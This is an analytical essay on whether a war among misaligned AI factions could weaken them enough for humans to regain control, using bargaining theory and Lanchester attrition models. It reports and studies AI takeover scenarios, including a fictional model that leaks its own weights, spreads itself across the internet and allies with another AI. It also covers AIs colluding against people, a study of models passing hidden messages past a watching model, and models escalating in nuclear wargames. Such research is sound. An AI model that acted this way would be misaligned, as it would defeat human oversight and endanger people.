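# Whether a war between AI factions could exhaust them and let humans regain control

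## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Discussions of the danger from advanced AI usually concern a single system that outgrows its rivals and takes power from people. In a less common scenario, several powerful systems with conflicting goals fight one another. Some writers think these systems might weaken one another so much that none could suppress the surviving humans, who could then take back control, alone or with help from an AI on their side.

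The scenario concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what its developers or people in general intend. An aligned AI reliably acts for the people it ought to serve. People, with or without an aligned AI, are the third party, affected by the war but not one of its main belligerents. Exhaustion means that the war has left every fighting side too weak to impose its will on that third party.

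### The snipe, the clam and the fisherman

Wu Jialin makes this argument in a 2022 dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, which compares rule by one AI with a world in which several compete. The argument applies to Wu's worst case, in which AIs already rule the Earth and care nothing for people. They keep people as slaves while slaves are useful, ignore them later, and eliminate any who get in the way. Human survival would then depend on the whim of a single ruling AI, but Wu thinks competition among several could help people in two ways. First, an AI might obstruct the extermination if it believed that its rivals would gain more from human extinction than it would. Second, citing the Chinese proverb "When the snipe and the clam fight, the fisherman gets the profit", Wu suggests that an AI might deal with other AIs first because they are more dangerous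 to it than people are. That would leave people free to "recuperate a little bit and covertly increase their strength".

The idea that an AI would deal with its strongest rivals first is reasonable, and even a pessimist can accept it. In a forum essay on war between AIs, the pseudonymous A. Nobody argues that an AI busy exterminating people would expose itself to far more capable opponents. But the essay also predicts that one overwhelming strike would decide the war, perhaps in seconds, and that the winner would then turn on people because they could build another rival. It offers no evidence for that speed, but even in a slower war, this order of targets would protect people only until the AI had dealt with its rivals.

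Wu also assumes that humans would be outside the fight, like the fisherman in the proverb. The fisherman is on the bank, out of reach, and neither animal has any use for him. People would be living among the power lines, ports and data centres that the machines were fighting over, and could be targets themselves. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) points out that killing everyone would stop other teams from building competing AIs, and that a hostile AI might threaten people in order to blackmail a friendly one. AI factions that hate each other might also cooperate against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the example of rival colonial powers, which had fought each other for generations and still cooperated to enslave native peoples. It argues that this happens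 because the powerful can bargain with one another faster and more often than the weak can bargain with any of them.

The story behind the proverb fits the hope rather badly. In the version in Brandt (1927), *Introduction to Literary Chinese*, the state of Zhao is about to attack the state of Yan, and Su Dai goes to the ruler of Zhao to plead for Yan. He describes a clam sunning itself by a river. A bird pecks at its flesh, the clam shuts on the bird's beak, neither will let go, and a fisherman takes them both. Su Dai warns that Yan and Zhao would wear each other out in the same way, and he fears that Qin would be the fisherman. The ruler calls off the attack. Brandt's translation and the Chinese text in Stanford's *Zhàn Guó Cè 戰國策 Strategems of the Warring States* both describe Qin as the strong state. So the original fisherman stood for a great power that could take advantage of the war,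 and the warning about it prevented the war. An AI capable of planning a war could presumably follow Su Dai's reasoning too.

A further difficulty is that Wu defines competition between AIs as a situation in which none of them can destroy or control the others, and which stays stable for a significant time. Such a standoff may well give people time, but it wouldn't in itself weaken the AIs, which could grow during it. The claim that they would exhaust each other needs a separate argument that they would do each other serious and lasting damage.

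Other discussions of war between AIs do not explain how humans could regain control. Turchin and Denkenberger considered war between superintelligent AIs under-explored because most people working on AI safety expected either one AI to outpace the rest or several to negotiate and merge. They thought such a war might involve cyber attacks, economic attrition or open fighting, and might shift between these whenever one side saw an advantage. They expected rival AIs either to share the world peacefully or to fight until one AI or a small group ruled it, and neither outcome leaves humans an opportunity to regain control.

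Readers of Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* also raised the question. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* summarises the post's argument as starting from human-level AI that arrives by 2036 and spreads quickly through a broad range of jobs. One reader asked whether humans could take advantage if several powerful AIs with competing goals emerged at around the same time. The reader added that a war between them seemed a bad outcome either way, since human wars may benefit some animals but still leave humans with the power to shape the world. The reader also conceded that fierce competition early on might at least give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the post's scope. A stronger objection to hoping for such a war is that people could lose more in it than the machines.

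### What a faction is and what would weaken it

An AI faction is a set of AI systems that share goals, act together and control their own hardware or weapons. Factions need not match companies or countries. A single faction can include copies of one model running in a dozen countries, or models from rival developers.

Several factions could exist if no developer has a decisive lead. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed in 2018 that about a hundred teams were working towards human-level AI, all within two years of one another. If their successes were evenly spaced, they would come about seven days apart, which may be too little time for the first AI to secure its position. Wu adds that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not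 control the world. In the meantime, a rival has an easier task than the leader because it only has to block the leader. A faction could also split off from an existing one. If an AI escaped, its owners might send a remaining copy to hunt it. Turchin and Denkenberger consider this the most immediate danger to a runaway AI and a possible route to war.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a detailed fictional scenario, shows several of these routes at once. Three American companies stay within about a month of each other in AI development. One of their models, Agent-4, becomes misaligned and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It then allies with the leading Chinese model, while a third model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.

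The scenario also illustrates how much a faction's strength depends on compute (the chips that AI systems run on, and the power to run them). Weights are easy to copy and very hard to eliminate, but they do nothing until someone runs them. Agent-4 could copy its own weights out of the company at any time, but it holds that move in reserve because outside, it would have little compute and no powerful allies. Later it spreads its weights across the internet and persuades governments to run it in their data centres. Even then, its host countries expect the United States to overtake them because the Americans have so much more compute.

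Weakening a faction mostly means damaging physical things. Losing chips reduces the number of copies it can run, or slows them down. Losing electricity idles its remaining chips and stops its factories. Wu illustrates the energy involved with the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It ran on about 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, which together would draw more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a human player's brain.

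These losses differ in how long they last. Suppose, with invented figures, that two factions could each run 100,000 copies of their model before a war and can each run 20,000 after it. The first has kept all its chips but lost four-fifths of its electricity supply. The second has plenty of electricity but has lost four-fifths of its chips. Counting only running copies would make them seem equally weak when the fighting stops, but the first returns to full strength as soon as it repairs its power supply, while the second has to make or seize enough chips to run another 80,000 copies.

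Manufacturing therefore matters most beyond the immediate aftermath, and the main uncertainty is how much of it still needs people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) recommends monitoring the share of the labour, chips and power used by AI that still requires humans, alongside AI capability. It argues that this dependence gives people leverage, and therefore time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the two populations mathematically and finds that, where AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also slows AI reproduction and leaves AI more vulnerable to shocks.

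A faction could lose every human worker and still recover if it had a self-sufficient machine industry, meaning mines, power plants, chip factories and robots that can maintain and copy themselves without human workers. A faction that still depended on human labor would have a reason to spare people, but also a reason to capture them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a young AI might enslave a limited number of humans to build the infrastructure it needed.

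### Staying alive and being in charge

Survival means that some people remain alive, whoever is in control. Recovery of control means that people, or AI acting for them, again decide what happens to the world's weapons, industry and computing. Several arguments that seem to support recovery of control support only survival.

People could survive a rivalry between AIs without regaining control. Wu's point about obstruction is one example, since an AI that blocks a rival's plan to exterminate people does not thereby give them any power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. In one of its cases, a local superintelligence is too powerful for people to punish but must compete with rivals for human output. It could have good reason to keep its people fed and working, though they would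 still be working for it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a gentler version, in which the ruling AI moves into space and leaves behind a guardian system to stop people from building another AI. Life on Earth might go on much as it does now, but people could not change the arrangement.

Conversely, in the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people could die out even if AI mostly works for them, because the conditions for human survival can be stricter than the conditions for AI to be aligned on balance.

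*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them when the outcome is not already certain. Whoever has control must be able to choose and revise goals. They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and systems under them must also work toward roughly the same goals.

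On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. This matters for the fisherman argument, which tends to assume that control passes to whoever survives the war. Two ruined AI factions and a ruined human society could coexist for years with nobody in control of much. Exhausting the AIs would remove an obstacle, but it would not give the human survivors a government, a communications network or a way to find out which data centres are still running.

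Chin and colleagues also argue that control depends on who holds it and at what level. Survivors in one valley might run their own farms and clinics while an AI faction held every chip factory on the continent. One army might regain control of its country's weapons and leave everyone else with no say. Local control like the valley's is worth having, but it falls short of recovery as defined above because a faction that kept the factories could overrule it later.

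### Five conditions

Anyone judging a scenario in which people profit from a war between AI factions has to check five things.

1. The factions do not settle early. If they strike a bargain before the damage is severe, or one side wins quickly, exhaustion never arrives.
2. The victor is left weak. What counts is its residual strength, the share of its pre-war capacity that it keeps when the fighting stops, measured against what people have left.
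3. People keep enough capacity to act, which takes more than survivors: food, organisation, skills, and some weapons or machines of their own.
4. They can actually take control of the weapons, industry and computing that remain.
5. They do so before a surviving faction rebuilds.

The window for people to regain control opens when the factions are exhausted and closes when a surviving faction is again too strong to challenge. The first two conditions determine whether the window opens, and the other three determine whether people can use it. All five must hold for people to regain control this way, which can be unlikely even if each condition looks likely. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time.

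The conditions also conflict with each other. A longer and more destructive war makes a weak victor more likely, but it also does more damage to the farms, grids and governments that people would need afterwards. And if the factions still depend on human workers, they will rebuild slowly, but they will have the strongest reason to seize those workers as soon as the fighting ends.

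## Whether the factions would fight to exhaustion or settle first

People can benefit from a war between AI factions only if the factions fight until they are weak, and armed rivals often have good reason to stop well before that. War destroys things both sides want, so if the rivals could agree in advance on who would win, they could divide the stakes accordingly and avoid the losses.

### Why a deal usually exists

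*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states bargaining over $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same arithmetic applies to two equally strong AI factions competing for the world's industry and computing. If the whole prize counts as 1 and each faction, for illustration, wins with probability 0.5 and loses 0.2 by fighting, war is worth 0.3 to each. Both would then do better with any split that gives one faction between 0.3 and 0.7, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. In general, a side that wins with probability p and loses c by fighting will accept any share above p − c. The range is as wide as the two sides' losses from fighting added together, so a more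 destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon measures the losses from war against the value of the prize, so a faction that hopes to use most of the galaxy might regard losing half the Earth's data centres as a small loss. If each side lost 0.01 by fighting instead of 0.2, the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 0.49 and 0.51. A deal would still be possible, but a slight disagreement about who was stronger could rule it out.

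Fearon's model has only two parties, but a possible human recovery adds a third. Suppose that a war to exhaustion would give humans a 0.3 chance of taking everything (again an illustrative figure, not Fearon's). Each faction's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and war is worth only 0.15 to each. The range of settlements that both prefer to war widens to between 0.15 and 0.85. A credible human recovery therefore gives the factions another reason to stop, just as the threat from Qin persuaded the ruler of Zhao to call off his attack on Yan. The better the factions understand this risk, the less likely they are to fight the war that human recovery depends on.

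Humans might still regain control if the factions underestimated them. They might also do so if each faction expected to win too quickly for people to matter, since the 0.3 applies only to a war that leaves both sides weak. But the factions could also deal with the threat from people by disarming or killing them before fighting each other.

### How rational rivals can miss the deal

Fearon considers three explanations for why wars would happen even if a deal nearly always exists: private information, stakes that can't be divided, and promises that can't be enforced.

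Private information matters because it can lead rivals to disagree about who would win. If both factions in the example were certain of victory, each would value war at 0.8, and no split could give both of them that much. They could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither can take the other's word. Proving its strength can also lose a faction its advantage. If it had found a way into its rival's power grid, demonstrating this would probably prompt the rival to close the gap. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such failures come from the bargainers' incentives and not from a lack of ability, so smarter AIs may not avoid them by default.

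Disagreement about strength explains why a war starts better than how long it lasts, because fighting shows each side what the other can do. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites Fearon's work on civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Wars between states tend to be much shorter. The 78 that Powell counts between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. AI factions that shared countries, networks and power grids might more closely resemble the sides in a civil war, but if they thought and built faster than people, they could go through the same stages in far less time.

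Some stakes also look impossible to divide. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. AI factions might dispute which of them should design the next generation of AI. Rivals can still compensate the loser or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell shows that a lottery is always better than war for settling such disputes. If a faction has an even chance of winning the prize in a war, drawing lots gives it the same chance and destroys nothing. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as another case of promises that nobody can enforce.

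So whether a war runs to exhaustion depends mostly on whether the factions could trust each other to keep a bargain.

### The case that AIs would ally

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs would find trust easier than people do, for three reasons. First, the powerful can bargain with one another quickly. Second, very capable AIs would come to think alike, because there is a best way to reason about any given problem. Each could then predict that the others would keep a bargain if it did, much as two criminals who know each other well can give the police matching alibis without rehearsing. Third, AIs might read each other's code and build a joint successor whose values would be a weighted sum of their own. They would give the successor all their resources and let it keep the peace.

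People could not join this bargain because they could not check what the successor valued. If they knew how to check, they would presumably have built an aligned AI already. The AIs could teach people how, but would gain little, since each additional party would reduce the others' shares.

Some evidence suggests that AIs can cooperate against people's interests. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations that adopted software to set their prices. Where two stations competed, the software raised margins by 28 per cent, apparently because the programs had learned not to undercut each other. They also describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it.

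Neither result involves AIs that could destroy each other, and the technical arguments are weaker than the essay suggests. Two AIs that reason equally well could both conclude that they should cheat. To rule that out, each must treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar opponent will choose, and only some decision theorists accept that step. Hammond and colleagues also report that reading an opponent's code, though useful in theory, has not yet been applied in practice.

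A reader who replied to the essay objects on different grounds, predicting that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition, with some regard for people as the obvious thing to agree on, and that misaligned AIs would ally only in response. The reader compares the misaligned side to the Axis powers, which would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won the Second World War. If the reader is right, misaligned AIs might well fight each other eventually, but only after people had lost.

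### A scenario that ends in a settlement

The AI Futures Project scenario, published in early 2026, describes how such a bargain might come about. Its author wrote it at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. In the scenario, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally Deep-2, keep gaining from helping each other because neither can seize power alone.

By the end of 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 have access to drones, missiles and the beginnings of a biological arsenal, but they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent and expect the United States to pull ahead soon. An Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates fails to start the wider war they were hoping for. They then contact Elara-3, the aligned American model, and offer to leave it the Earth in return for most of space. Deep-2 receives 50 per cent of space,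 Agent-4 receives 25 per cent, and Elara-3 holds the other 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

The misaligned pair get three-quarters of space even though they would probably lose an all-out war. Bargaining theory can explain this. Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill, and its opponents do not. An AI that cares about people has more to lose from a war, so its opponents can demand a larger share in return for peace. To use invented figures, if the pair had a 30% chance of winning and war were as bad for Elara-3's side as losing half of space, Elara-3 would accept any deal that left the pair with less than 80%.

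Enforcement is the hardest part of the deal. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to police it, but Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attack if the treaty fails. The author also considers that outcome plausible, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show that a settlement is likely, but it does show how elaborate the enforcement might need to be. No faction is exhausted in the scenario, and people end up with the Earth because a strong AI bargained for them.

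### Why war could come anyway, and last

The most general reason for a bargain to fail is that one side is growing faster than the other. A faction that is weak now but will soon be strong wants to avoid war, so it promises its rival a generous share. Once it is strong, it will have an incentive to take that share back. The rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

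Powell works out how big a shift in strength has to be to cause a war. Let d be the fraction of the prize that war destroys, and suppose both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining side will fight if the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

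Suppose a faction has an even chance of winning a war today but expects only a 20 per cent chance next year, and war leaves the winner with 0.8 of the prize. Fighting now gives the faction an expected 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the prize. If it waits, its rival can insist on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, leaving it 0.36, so it fights. If it expected its chance to fall only to 30 per cent, waiting would leave it 0.44 and it would keep the peace. If an immediate war also gave humans a 0.3 chance of taking everything, fighting would be worth only 0.28 to the faction, and it would keep the peace even if it expected its chance to fall to 20 per cent.

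Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects the balance of power to shift in conflicts between AI and people, because AI abilities grow with data and compute, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may also learn to improve themselves. Steady growth gives rivals time to keep adjusting the terms of a settlement, but a sudden jump does not. Two AI factions would both be growing, so the balance between them would depend on the gap in their abilities. That gap could open quickly if one faction found a better training method and kept it secret.

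Concessions can themselves shift the balance of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967, high ground that would have strengthened whoever held it in the next dispute. A chip factory would do the same for an AI faction. A faction that gave one up to keep the peace could run fewer copies of itself at the next negotiation, and its rival could then demand another. Fearon notes, however, that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength.

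A first-strike advantage can also prevent a settlement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone, and whoever is shot cannot retaliate later. Suppose that whichever AI faction attacks first wins with probability 0.75, and that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 0.2 of the prize. Striking first is then worth 0.55 of the prize to each faction, and no division can give both that much.

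Fearon doubts that advantages this large are common. European leaders in July 1914 greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first, but even they did not believe that one side would want to attack no matter what diplomats agreed. More often, a smaller advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other disputes harder to settle. AI factions might come closer to the extreme case if they relied on secret software flaws that could be exploited only once. But a successful surprise attack makes for a short war and a strong winner, so it would not exhaust the factions in the way humans would need to regain control.

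A long war requires factions that can neither defeat each other nor trust a truce. They could easily mistrust a truce, because a rival could keep running in data centres they did not know about. In the AI Futures Project scenario, intelligence agencies search for undeclared compute and hope they have kept it below 5 per cent of the total. A truce would also give both sides time to rebuild. A faction ahead on the battlefield but slower at building might prefer to keep fighting, even with heavy losses, because its position would get worse during a pause. Powell adds that peace can itself consume a lot of resources. If each faction had to keep devoting much of its resources to defence for as long as the other existed, it might prefer a war that could remove the threat for good.

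AIs may eventually be able to make firmer promises than people can, but the same ability would let them make firmer threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack killed or disabled its leaders. They also warn of commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. If both succeed and the demands conflict, neither can back down.

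A war can also become more destructive than either side wanted because the two sides cannot agree on its limits. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side benefits from restraint only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

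Human armies have often settled on limits to their fighting without negotiating them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, obvious lines such as a coast, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when both sides have the same kinds of things to protect. Goldstein thinks wars between AI and people would lack this symmetry, because an AI might have no cities or civilians.

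Two AI factions would both have data centres and chip factories to lose, so they might tacitly agree to spare them. Unless they still depended on human workers, they would have no population to protect and would gain nothing from a ban on biological weapons. The limits they found easiest to agree on could therefore protect their industry and leave people exposed. Such a limited war might last for years, exhausting humans but neither faction.

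### What simulated crises have found

Researchers have begun to test how current models behave in a crisis by having them play rival leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which two players each led a nuclear-armed superpower. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

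| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice to the maximum.

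GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This resembles the logic of preventive war, since a player that will lose when time runs out gains nothing by waiting. Its opponents also misjudged it badly. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted restraint and lost.

In two games between copies of the same model, similarity and credibility were not enough to produce a settlement, which bears on the claim that similar AIs will cooperate. The players in each game found each other credible, but two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns. However, each pairing played only one game, and a player that does not know it is facing a copy has no reason to expect matching choices.

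Other studies also found a tendency to escalate. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, models controlled eight countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing through a US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than human experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

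Models behave very differently from one another in simpler games. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores.

These experiments are weak evidence about whether powerful AI factions would settle. The models played human leaders with personalities assigned by the researchers, and had no goals of their own at stake. Payne's players could announce their intentions, but they could not inspect each other's code or build a joint enforcer, and the case for an alliance relies on those abilities. No third party stood to benefit from their exhaustion, and one side won under the rules even when time ran out. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used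 different scenarios from the games without them, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the three. The experiments do undermine the assumption that an AI that reasons well about a crisis will therefore find a peaceful way out of it.

### Telling a short war from a long one

A scenario in which AI factions fight to exhaustion should explain what stops them from making a deal after the first month. Rivals with conflicting goals often make deals, so conflicting goals alone are not enough of an explanation. If the war began because each side overrated its own strength, the early fighting should correct the mistake and make a settlement more likely. If both sides know how strong they are and still keep fighting, the cause is probably that neither trusts the other to keep a deal, and the war could last much longer.

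The factions' ability to verify an agreement is therefore the best indicator of whether they would settle. They are more likely to settle if they can count each other's chips, inspect each other's data centres and set up an enforcer that both accept. They are less likely to if they can hide large amounts of compute or have committed themselves to threats that are carried out automatically. Relative growth matters almost as much. Two factions that grow at the same pace can agree on a division and expect it to hold, whereas a faction that is falling behind has a reason to fight now and to refuse any pause that would help its rival rebuild.

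How long the war lasts depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a first strike can destroy most of a rival's chips or power supply, the war will probably end before either side is exhausted. A long war is more plausible if each faction has many scattered sites, working backups and defences that hold. Even then, factions that avoid attacking each other's factories, or that replace their losses as fast as they suffer them, could fight indefinitely without becoming weak. Researchers can use attrition models to estimate how much strength the eventual winner would keep.

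These signs can only shift the odds. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like Fearon's are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A scenario may reasonably include some bad luck at the start, but it becomes much less believable if the factions must keep failing to reach a deal for months while both can see humans preparing to retake control.

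## How much strength a victor would keep

Even a long war would give people a chance to regain control only if it left the winner weak. Military analysts study this with attrition models, which calculate how quickly opposing forces wear each other down. The best known are two laws that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out around the start of the First World War.

### Lanchester's two laws

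Suppose two armies fight with rifles on open ground, where every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy. Each army's losses per minute then depend on how many enemy soldiers are still firing. Let A and B be the number of soldiers still fighting in each army, and let a and b be the number of enemies that one soldier from each army hits per minute. Army A then loses bB soldiers per minute, and army B loses aA.

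Dividing the first rate by the second shows that A loses bB/aA soldiers for each one that B loses. This ratio falls as A pulls ahead, because more of its soldiers are shooting at fewer targets. Adding up the losses over the battle shows that aA² − bB² stays constant. This is the square law, under which an army's fighting strength depends on the square of its numbers. If the soldiers are equally good and B fights to the last, A ends with the square root of A² − B² soldiers, where A and B are the starting numbers. An army of 100 that destroys an army of 50 has about 87 soldiers left.

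The linear law describes a fight in a narrow pass, where only a fixed number from each side can reach the front. The rest have to wait, so equally skilled armies lose soldiers one for one. The winner keeps A − B soldiers, or 50 in the same example.

| Loser's starting strength (winner starts with 100) | Winner keeps, square law | Winner keeps, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 50 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 |
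| 90 | 44 | 10 |
| 99 | 14 | 1 |

Two AI factions fighting under the square law would exhaust each other only if they were almost exactly matched. For the winner to keep less than a fifth of its strength, the loser would have to start with at least 98 per cent as much strength as the winner. Under the linear law, just over 80 per cent would be enough.

The winner's strength also has to be low compared with what people have left. Suppose people could field a force worth 20 on the same scale. They could beat the winner of a 100-against-99 war, which would have 14 left. The winner of a 100-against-90 war would have 44 left, and under the square law it could destroy the human force while losing only about 5.

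The faster AI factions grow, the closer their race has to be for a war to exhaust them, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in strength. Suppose two factions both double in strength every six months and one is a month ahead (again, illustrative figures). The one behind has 89 per cent of the leader's strength, so the leader would win a square-law war with about 45 per cent of its force intact. If both doubled every month, a one-month lead would leave the winner with about 87 per cent.

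Better weapons or software can make up for smaller numbers, but less easily under the square law. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) compares a force whose members fight 30 per cent better with one that has 20 per cent more members. The better fighters win under the linear law, but the larger force wins under the square law, because 1.2 squared is 1.44, which is more than 1.3. Under the square law, a faction outnumbered two to one would need drones four times as effective as its rival's to fight to a draw.

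A united force can also keep most of its strength against an enemy of equal total size that is divided. In another of Johnson and MacKay's examples, 100 soldiers fight two groups of 50 equally good opponents, one group after the other. The united force has 87 soldiers left after the first fight and 71 after the second. Scattering data centres makes a faction harder to destroy in one strike, but if the sites cannot support one another, a rival could defeat them one at a time and keep most of its strength.

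Both laws also assume that the loser fights until it has nothing left. Under the square law, if a force of 90 surrendered to a force of 100 after losing half its strength, the winner would keep about 63 instead of 44.

### Which law fits real fighting

The square law applies only when the larger side can concentrate its fire on the smaller and aim accurately. Johnson and MacKay describe a fight in Wyoming in 1867 where the larger side couldn't do this. Crazy Horse led about a thousand Sioux warriors against 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians behind a ring of wagons. The warriors attacked up a narrow ravine, where those in front blocked the fire of those behind, and the defenders held out. Blind fire also moves results closer to the linear law, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit.

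Drones that share information about targets might come close to the square law. The linear law might better describe missiles fired into areas where a rival could have hidden data centres, or a cyber attack that has to pass through a few network connections. Factions that hide their hardware well could therefore wear each other down even if they were less evenly matched than the square law would require.

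Missile exchanges can behave differently from both. The salvo model, which Wayne Hughes developed for naval warfare, subtracts the missiles a fleet intercepts from those its enemy fires accurately. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies it alongside Lanchester's laws to the cheap drones used in Ukraine.

Suppose two factions each have 10 launchers. Each launcher can fire 4 accurate missiles and intercept 3, and one hit destroys a launcher. If both factions fire at once, each faces 40 missiles and stops 30, and the remaining 10 destroy all its launchers. If each launcher could intercept 4 missiles, neither side would lose any. With the original defences, a faction that fired first could destroy all its rival's launchers without losing any of its own. So a small change in defences or timing can determine whether the war ruins both sides, one or neither.

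Neither of Lanchester's laws has a good record on land. Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against historical data. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law. One of the nine, by Hartley and Helmbold (1995), found that the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit the square law when treated as one battle. When treated as three successive battles, it fit the square law, but it also fit a model with constant casualties. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) rejected both laws for that campaign. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested the models on detailed daily data from the two battles.

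More elaborate formulas can fit past battles better. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reduces the error for German forces in the first phase of Kursk from 7 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. But a formula that fits a past battle may not predict a new one. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that Lanchester's equations always give the same result from the same starting forces, whereas real battles are often unpredictable.

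Johnson and MacKay conclude that real battles usually come closer to the linear law, because the weaker side can often stop its opponent from ganging up. This makes exhaustion somewhat more likely. But these tests cover battles between human armies that mostly lasted days or weeks, and a war between AI factions might combine several kinds of fighting. The laws are more useful for showing how much depends on the starting balance than for forecasting how much strength a winner would keep.

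### Why three factions could exhaust each other more easily

With three or more AI factions, a war could exhaust them all even if they were far from equal. *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) extends the square law to any number of sides. In the model, each side can divide its fire among its enemies and change the division at any time. Each side tries to maximise its own surviving force minus the total surviving force of its enemies, and the fighting continues until at most one side is left.

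In the model, a side wins if it could defeat all the others combined, and if no side could, everyone is destroyed. When all sides are equally effective, the winner must start out larger than all its rivals combined. Three hypothetical factions with strengths of 50, 40 and 30 would therefore destroy one another. If only the first two fought, the larger would win with a strength of 30 left.

The sides end up destroyed because whenever one comes close to being able to beat the rest, the others attack it. Two sides could agree to eliminate the third first, but the third could use its last shots to leave them evenly matched. Such precision is unrealistic, and a small error would let one of the two win, so Kress and colleagues expect all sides to prefer keeping the balance. Their result holds despite small reinforcements, mistakes and random events, provided that none makes one side dominant.

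A version based on the linear law gives the same two outcomes. With three equally effective sides, the largest must exceed the second largest plus twice the smallest to win, which makes victory even harder.

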